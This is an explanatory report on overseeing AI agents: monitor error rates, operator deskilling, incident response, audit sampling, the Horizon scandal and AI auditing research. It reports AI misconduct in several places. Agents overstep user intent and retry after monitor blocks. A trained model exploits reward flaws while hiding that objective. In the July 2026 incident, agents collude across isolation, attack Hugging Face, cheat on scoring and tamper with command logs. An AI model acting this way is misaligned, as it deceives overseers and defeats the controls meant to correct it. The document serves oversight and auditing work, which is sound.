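The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

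The case for having AI do the reviewing is that people do worse under ordinary conditions. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught six that it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

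Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Suppose the hypothetical company used a monitor that missed 17% of harmful requests and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. It would flag about ten of the 2,000 requests a day, eight of them harmless. If it blocked everything it flagged, 1.7 harmful requests would get through each week, compared with three when the clerk reads everything. But if it passed the flagged requests to a clerk who still missed 30% of the harmful ones, 4.2 would get through (the 1.7 that the monitor missed, plus 30% of the other 8.3), which is worse than having the clerk read everything.

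The combination would do better only if the clerk missed fewer than about 16% of the flagged requests. With only ten a day to read, the clerk may manage this, but in Yan's experiment the automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46% of them.

### Monitoring the monitor

An automated monitor can also fail, so it needs monitoring too. It may share the agent's weaknesses, especially if both use models from the same company, as in Claude Code. An agent may also try another way to do the task after the monitor blocks it. Claude Code permits this, but hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had stopped asking for permission after several refusals but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still complying with them.

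Adding a second AI monitor would only shift the problem to that monitor. Somarouthu's team gives difficult judgements to models from three companies and gathers more evidence when the models disagree. This is sensible, but the models may all agree on a wrong answer.

A better approach is to test the monitor on deliberately planted harmful actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor's miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Operators should therefore repeat their tests after every update to the monitor.

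Reading a random sample of the actions a monitor allowed is less effective than testing it with planted harmful actions, because real ones are rare. If one allowed action in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 100 would include a harmful one less than 10% of the time. Testing also requires many planted actions, because a monitor that misses 14% of harmful actions still has about a 5% chance of catching all of them in a test of 20.

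These tests can show how well a monitor handles the kinds of harm that testers thought to plant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They can do this properly only if they have few enough requests to read and know the system well enough to judge them. That knowledge can fade when automation handles most tasks.

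## Keeping operators able to diagnose faults and take over

Operators mostly learn how a system fails by dealing with its ordinary faults. Automation usually takes over handling those faults first and leaves people the ones it can't handle, so they face the hardest faults with little practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and engineers now apply her paper to AI agents.

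### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who see operators as unreliable may try to remove them from the system, but they still leave operators every task too difficult to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced plant operators can move a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

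Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process. People build it by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge therefore expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

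Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

Operators also struggle to monitor automation, since people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

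Operators get even less practice as automation becomes more reliable. Suppose five engineers handle 100 faults a year, or 20 each. If automation starts resolving 95 of them, each engineer handles only one a year, and it is one the automation couldn't resolve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how quickly skills fade. It also combines three problems that need separate evidence: an expert can lose an old skill, a learner can fail to acquire a new one, and either can lack knowledge of a particular system. In the Apache case, for example, skilled engineers did not know that their update process would spread the change.

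### Losing an old skill

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing only procedures done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

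AI may not have caused the fall, because the mix of patients or the season could also have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

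| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This study is better evidence than the Polish one because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and removed the AI for everyone. But it was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a loss almost as large as the one in the Polish study is possible. These doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The case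 that experts lose skills after months of using AI is therefore weak, and neither study covers the many years that concerned Bainbridge.

### Failing to learn a new skill

The evidence about learning is stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

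The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin put it at 17%. The group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the other 26 ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an operator most needs when taking over. The people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them unaided, which probably taught them how to find them.

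How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to find their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more interested in learning.

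The Next Web's *Never-skilling* cites the experiment as evidence that beginners who use AI may never become competent and describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. The study also took only about an hour, so it can't show whether people who used AI would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. Records of AI use can't settle this either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the use of existing skills is much easier to see in such records than the formation of new ones.

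### Not knowing one's own system

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what people know about code they have just produced. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned students to use either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the chatbot group had to write or adapt the code themselves.

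The agent group built better games in less time. But they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if someone changed a line. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better because they started with code that worked better. When the researchers adjusted for this difference in starting code, the agent group did worse.

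Among students who used the agent, beginners produced code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood it less. A manager could not have told the two groups apart by looking only at the finished games. Engineers responsible for a live system might pay more attention than these students, who did not know they would be questioned afterward and would never have to maintain the game.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested how beginners diagnosed a fault in an enrolment app they had built. The researchers damaged the code that waited for data and undid failed requests, but the app still seemed to work under good conditions. Beginners who had used AI without restrictions mostly looked for the fault in the buttons and other visible parts, because they had never dealt with the code behind them.

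In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of working developers, respondents said that with AI they less often stepped through code line by line and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. They may have kept the ability to debug, or the AI may now be finding many of the bugs.

### Should an AI agent answer the alarm first?

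In 2026, engineers began to argue about whether AI agents should be the first to respond when a website or other service fails. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that they should. Companies limit the number of alarms to avoid waking engineers too often. Agents could instead investigate thousands of small irregularities, close the false alarms and write repairs for an engineer to approve. They would call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product to do this.

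Parts of the plan already work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude helps a team that maintains the company's systems for building and testing software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and engineers review most of its repairs before they take effect. One evening, a colleague reported that about 44 tests weren't running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. An engineer had it switched back, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the repair had worked. The article promotes Anthropic's product and doesn't give the share of first analyses that were wrong.

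In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) agrees that agents handle routine incidents well, but points out that engineers use those incidents for practice. Kalache predicts that the average repair time will fall while the hardest incidents take longer. For example, a company might have 95 routine incidents that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each, an average of about 40 minutes. If agents cut the routine ones to five minutes and the hard ones grow to eight hours, the average falls to about 29 minutes, so a manager who watched only the average would see an improvement. Kalache has no data to support the prediction, and works for a company that partners with a maker of incident simulators.

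An agent that can repair a system must have permission to change it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) worries that an agent facing a problem it can't solve may try several repairs that make things worse before it calls anyone. The engineers who arrive then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself, which may still be making changes. This too is a prediction, but a company can prepare for it by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt and giving engineers a quick way to stop it.

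Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, has tried AI on real outages. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie praised Claude's ability to search logs. On New Year's Eve, it investigated some server errors and found about 200 accounts each sending requests with exactly 22 images. It linked them to some 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

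Claude was much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations. When they lose this cache, requests and errors rise together. Claude responded to this rise by recommending more servers every time, though the problem was the lost cache. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times, and thought a new colleague would have believed it immediately. Newer models may avoid this mistake. But Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when they need help, and here Claude was confidently wrong about a kind of failure its operators knew well.

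Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent posts its diagnosis of the team's noisiest alarm before any engineer looks. The team counts how often engineers reach a conclusion the agent did not. The trial could show that the agent handles a routine alarm, but not what it does in a rare failure. Engineers who see the agent's answer first may be more likely to agree with it, so they should write down their own diagnosis before reading it.

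### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents get less practice at the work itself and tire of approving requests, so they get worse at spotting mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers will examine them even less.

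They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long plan as it runs. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt.

Their evidence comes largely from related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and their claim goes beyond what the studies of skill found. Balepur and colleagues showed that people who supervise an agent learn less about the resulting code, but not that supervising it damages abilities they already have. Pedersen and colleagues looked for such damage in doctors and did not find it.

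Palcuie also worries about this, and asks what an engineer learns after approving a repair that Claude suggested and that worked. Motivation is also a problem. Engineers woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause, but they may leave it in place if an agent quietly fixes the fault every night.

### Practice, drills and rotation

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A software team could reserve some of its routine alarms for people:

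1. The team chooses alarms for which a half-hour delay would do no harm, and randomly reserves one in ten.
2. The agent investigates the reserved alarms as usual, but the software hides its findings.
3. An engineer investigates, then writes down a diagnosis and a proposed repair.
4. The engineer reads the agent's findings and checks any disagreement against the logs.

With 100 such alarms a month and five engineers, each engineer would handle two. The team would also learn how often the agent and the engineers are right, so this would be a fairer version of Tane's trial.

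Engineers need drills for faults that rarely happen. The organiser secretly breaks something in a test copy of the system, sets a time limit and has a way to stop the exercise. An observer records when the engineers notice, what they first suspect and what they do. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach people how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, drills should also teach general ways of investigating. Engineers should do some drills without the AI agent, because it may fail along with everything else, as when Palcuie's team has to repair Claude without Claude's help.

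Kalache recommends following the example of airlines, whose captains must have further training or a check every six months under US rules. But training doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Kalache also describes TransAsia Airways flight 235, on which the right engine's propeller stopped providing thrust shortly after takeoff. The aircraft could have flown on the left engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

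Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, and between working with and without AI, to give them rest and practice. But a rotation can include too many people. Palcuie notes that if 50 to 100 engineers shared on-call duty, each might do it only once a year, and nobody would make fixing the causes of alarms a priority. Keeping the group small and scheduling breaks makes more sense.

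They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or more training. They warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff, which might make people reluctant to take part.

The evidence for these remedies is thin. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to train people to detect some faults, but practice at recognising known faults did not prepare them for unknown ones. The two-hour course that Feary and colleagues gave MD-11 pilots had no significant effect by itself. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation and planted errors for overseers of AI agents but test neither, and Kalache gives no results for the incident simulator. A large company could test drills by randomly assigning some of its engineers to do them every month. After six months,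 it could give all the engineers the same unfamiliar failure and compare how long the two groups took to find the cause.

### Asking what people believed

Real failures are the other source of practice, and an incident review lets people learn from one even if they weren't there. A review that only establishes which part broke will miss the mistaken beliefs that delayed the repair. To find those, the reviewer can follow these steps:

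1. Save the chat messages, typed commands, alarms and graphs as people saw them at the time.
2. Interview each person separately, before they read an explanation of the failure. For each decision, ask what they thought was happening, why they thought so and what they expected their action to do.
3. Put the answers on one timeline with the logs, and mark where people disagreed with each other or with the system.
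4. Turn each mistaken belief into a prediction question and put it to engineers who were not involved.

AI can assemble the timeline, but Palcuie found that Claude tended to settle on a single cause and did not know the system's history, such as why nobody had tested a backup. The team has Claude mark uncertain passages and treats the review as a draft until a person has resolved them all. Writing reviews used to teach newer engineers how the system worked, so they should still do the interviews themselves.

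There is little evidence that reviews of past failures make engineers better at handling the next one. SNAFUcatchers learned a great deal from their reviews, but did not compare engineers who took part in them with those who did not.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing resources, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

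One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

The table shows how two copies interfered with each other. AWS did not publish the plan numbers, so these are invented.

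| What happened | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|
| Enactor A checked that plan 101 was newer than plan 100, then ran into unusual delays | 100 |
| Enactor B applied plan 140 everywhere and began deleting much older plans | 140 |
| Enactor A finally reached the main address and applied plan 101 | 101 |
| Enactor B's clean-up deleted plan 101 because it was so old | None |

DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any server. The three Enactors could not repair it because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every later update. Having three Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but not if two working ones interfered with each other.

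The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But the program that managed AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB to renew its claim on each server, and many claims had expired. Renewing them all took so long that the attempts timed out, and the program queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, which had renewed every claim by 5:28 a.m.

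A backlog of network settings caused the next problem. New servers started work before their settings arrived, so they sometimes failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. Automation then removed working capacity from service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal, which fixed the connection errors. No AI agent was involved, but the incident is close to what Hochstein fears, because an automated safeguard made the outage worse until people stopped it.

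AWS describes in detail what its systems did but hardly mentions what its engineers thought. The beliefs in this table are therefore inferred from the design, and some engineers may have understood the systems better than it suggests. A reviewer could use the questions to find out what they believed.

| Belief the event corrected | What happened | Question for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the start keeps old plans out | The check was out of date when Enactor A applied its plan | How long did you think an Enactor could take? |
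| Clean-up deletes only unused plans | It deleted the plan in force | Had you considered that an old plan could be active? |
| The Enactors can always restore the addresses | No Enactor could apply a new plan | When did you realise you would have to repair it by hand? |
| Server management recovers once the database returns | It got stuck renewing its claims | At 2:25, what did you expect to happen next? |
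| A server that fails a health check is faulty | Healthy servers failed | Did you first suspect the servers or the checks? |

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault, and began building tests of the server manager's recovery. AWS could also use the outage as a drill for engineers who weren't on duty that night. The organiser would pause one Enactor in a test copy of the system, let another finish a newer plan, and ask the engineers what will happen when the first one resumes.

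## Auditing an automated system

Engineers usually run their own drills and incident reviews. An audit adds the judgement of someone who is not responsible for the system's results. Customers, regulators and courts especially need that judgement, because they can rarely inspect the system themselves.

Researchers at Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, developed an influential procedure for auditing AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages: setting the scope, mapping the people and parts involved, collecting documents, testing the system, and reflecting on the results before deciding whether to release it. The auditors work for the company that builds the system and do most of their work before its release.

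Later proposals rely more on outsiders. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI companies, ranging from a short assessment to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Auditors of a system already in use also have the record of what it has done, which does not exist before release.

### The steps in order

Suppose the travel company asks someone in its finance department to audit the booking agent that bought a ticket from the wrong city. The audit could go as follows:

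1. Fix the criteria and scope. Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down what counts as a fault. Here, every ticket must leave from a city the traveller named or confirmed, cost no more than $1,500, and have the approval of someone who saw the departure city. The scope states which months and which versions of the agent the audit covers. Reid and colleagues point out that one organisation's controls cannot reach agents run by others, so if the airline also uses an agent, the auditor needs the airline's cooperation or has to stop at its door.
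2. Secure independence and access. The auditor should not report to the travel desk, and should be able to search the logs, the airline's bills and the inventory of automated processes directly. If the travel desk picks the records, it may leave out the awkward ones, even by accident.
3. Trace selected actions from result back to cause. The auditor picks tickets from the airline's bill and follows each one back through the approval and the booking agent to the traveller's request. Starting from the bill can reveal purchases that are missing from the log. The auditor should also trace a few from the log to the bill, to find purchases that the log contains but the airline never made.
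4. Repeat some of the actions. The auditor gives the recorded version of the agent the same requests many times in a test system.
5. Test the controls. The auditor tries to buy a $1,600 ticket, submits a request with no departure city, and stops the logging service to see who notices. The auditor also asks the travel clerks to predict what the agent will do in each case.
6. Report. Each finding states the criterion, the evidence, the likely cause, and who will make the repair by what date. The report also lists what the auditor could not check.
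7. Check the repairs. After that date, the auditor repeats the test that failed. An email from the travel desk that the problem is fixed is not enough.

A control can fail an audit even when every result is correct. If the clerks never see the departure city, the auditor should report this even if every ticket in the sample has the correct one.

### How many actions to check

Auditors usually have time to examine only a sample. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions a day, and an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no faults. If a fraction p of all actions is faulty, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

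(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system gets 1% of cases wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faults is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore rule out fault rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% is still possible, which would mean almost 100 faults a day in a system that handles 10,000 cases a day.

If the sample contains no faults, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. With one fault in a sample of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

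The same formula shows how large a sample has to be to find rarer faults:

| Fault rate | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time at two minutes per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 1,000 hours |

A 1-in-10,000 fault would occur about once a day in this system, but one auditor working full-time would need about six months to be reasonably sure of finding one.

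These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who misses one in five faults could rule out only fault rates above about 1.25% after finding none in a sample of 300. The result also applies only to the period and version sampled, so the auditor needs a new sample after any update to the AI model.

Random samples are especially bad at finding rare, severe faults, because they give a catastrophic action no more chance of selection than a trivial one. If one action in a million deletes a customer's records, it will happen about once every 100 days, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Auditors can look for such faults in other ways:

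- They can check every action of the most dangerous kinds, such as large payments and deletions.
- They can have a program compare all the results with an outside source, such as the airline's bills.
- They can start from complaints, disputed results and near failures.
- They can create dangerous situations in a test copy, because the worst fault may not have occurred yet.

Checking a system's past output can miss a dormant fault. The day before Knight Capital's losses, an auditor could have checked every order the firm had sent that week and found none from Power Peg, an old trading function still installed on its eighth server, because nothing had activated it yet.

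Auditors should report these targeted checks separately from the random sample. The targeted checks find more faults per hour, but auditors cannot use them to estimate how often faults occur overall.

### Horizon

For years, subpostmasters, who run local branches of the UK Post Office under contract, had to answer for the results of Horizon, an accounting system they could not audit. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu operated it. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes how the system worked.

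Every four or five weeks, subpostmasters counted their cash and stock and entered the totals. If Horizon calculated that the till should contain £100 more than it did, the subpostmaster had to add £100. For shortfalls above £150, they could ask for time to pay. They could dispute a shortfall by phoning a helpline, but Horizon's designers had deliberately left out a button for recording a dispute. A subpostmaster who did not complete the accounts using Horizon's figures could not open the branch for the next period.

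Subpostmasters could look up their transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and had to print them on till rolls. A Post Office witness compared the length of the roll for one busy day to the size of the courtroom. Only the audit data held by Fujitsu recorded which buttons someone had pressed, and Fujitsu charged the Post Office for requests.

The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to determine whether a software fault had caused a shortfall. In an earlier judgment in the same case (published by the public inquiry as *Post Office Group Litigation*), the court considered the "investigation" of shortfalls at the branch of Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmaster. The investigation appeared to have consisted only of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

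Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of the added transactions looked like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users logged on and off but not what they did. Experts found that staff had used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but little information survived about why they had used it.

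An audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young had already reported this problem, weak control over powerful user accounts, in 2011. Fraser found that nobody promptly corrected it, so the audit failed at its last step, checking that the problem had been fixed.

Fraser rejected the Post Office's expert's argument that a software fault would affect many branches and that the Post Office would therefore notice it quickly. One fault, the Callendar Square bug, remained in the system for five years. Others appeared only in unusual combinations of circumstances, such as when a subpostmaster did certain tasks at a particular speed. A random sample of transactions would probably have missed such faults, but an auditor who started from disputed shortfalls would have had a much better chance of finding them.

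The Post Office compared branch records with data from its clients, such as banks. Its staff issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts a year, but it had no comprehensive record of how many challenges by subpostmasters succeeded. The Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, another document from the inquiry, puts the share of successful challenges at 23%, but that figure seems to come from corrections involving a single bank, Santander.

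Fraser concluded that the original Horizon "was not remotely robust" and that until 2017 there was a material risk that the system would cause false shortfalls. The later version was far more reliable. By then, courts had wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) described the human impact as "disastrous" in the first volume of its final report. The other five volumes will cover the system's history and what people at the Post Office and Fujitsu did. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that these volumes were still some months from completion, so the inquiry has not yet published its full account of why the Post Office went on trusting Horizon.

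### How much access an auditor needs

The amount an auditor can learn about an AI model depends on how much of it the developer makes available:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and measure how often a behaviour appears | Behaviour that only an untried input triggers |
| Training data | Search for examples that could have taught the model a harmful behaviour | Behaviour that the model developed without a direct example |
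| Weights and internal activity | Retrain a copy, or use interpretability tools to look for what the model represents internally | Behaviour that the tools do not detect or that the auditor misinterprets |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden problem in a language model. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws described only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models would score highly. It avoided revealing this objective when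 asked.

Four teams who did not know about the objective had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways meant to expose the objective, and applying sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

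This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence about how much access they need. Only one team had limited access, and it may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had training data that included documents describing the flaws, a clue that might not exist if a model acquired an objective by accident.

A 2026 successor, *AuditBench*, tested many more models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and examined its answers. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, perhaps because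 it used the evidence poorly.

The two results are compatible, because people may make better use of internal access than this agent did. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, too, tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve an AI's predictions of how edits would change the model's behaviour. Auditors should therefore ask for deep access but also state what they found with it, because a report that mentions access to the weights may sound thorough even if the auditor learned nothing from them.

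### Investigating OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

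The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They reconstructed much of what happened by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that their main goal was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

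OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. To check how complete their records were, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that parts of many transcripts were missing. Overall, they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

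At least 96 transcripts showed one command when another had run, because agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI had copied the messages after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought the agents probably had not altered the messages significantly, but could not be sure.

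The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. One initially missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. The investigators caught these errors but expected there were others, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

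They could not establish why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They also could not repeat the main model's actions under different conditions, because OpenAI had restricted the model and they had no access to it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded other important questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned fixes would work.

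The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered whether harsh criticism would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a conflict for any auditor who depends on a company's goodwill.

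The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for broader investigations that also examine the role of training. METR says these could take weeks or months. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation* wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law require it after serious incidents. Investigators with such powers would not need to negotiate the scope of their work, but they would still face false records and more text than they could read.

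### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The duties that most affect operators and auditors are in five articles:

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
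|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits, known risks and oversight, and explain how to collect and interpret its logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
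| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives European standards bodies time to write detailed standards. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows these standards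 complies with the corresponding duties. A separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI already applies.

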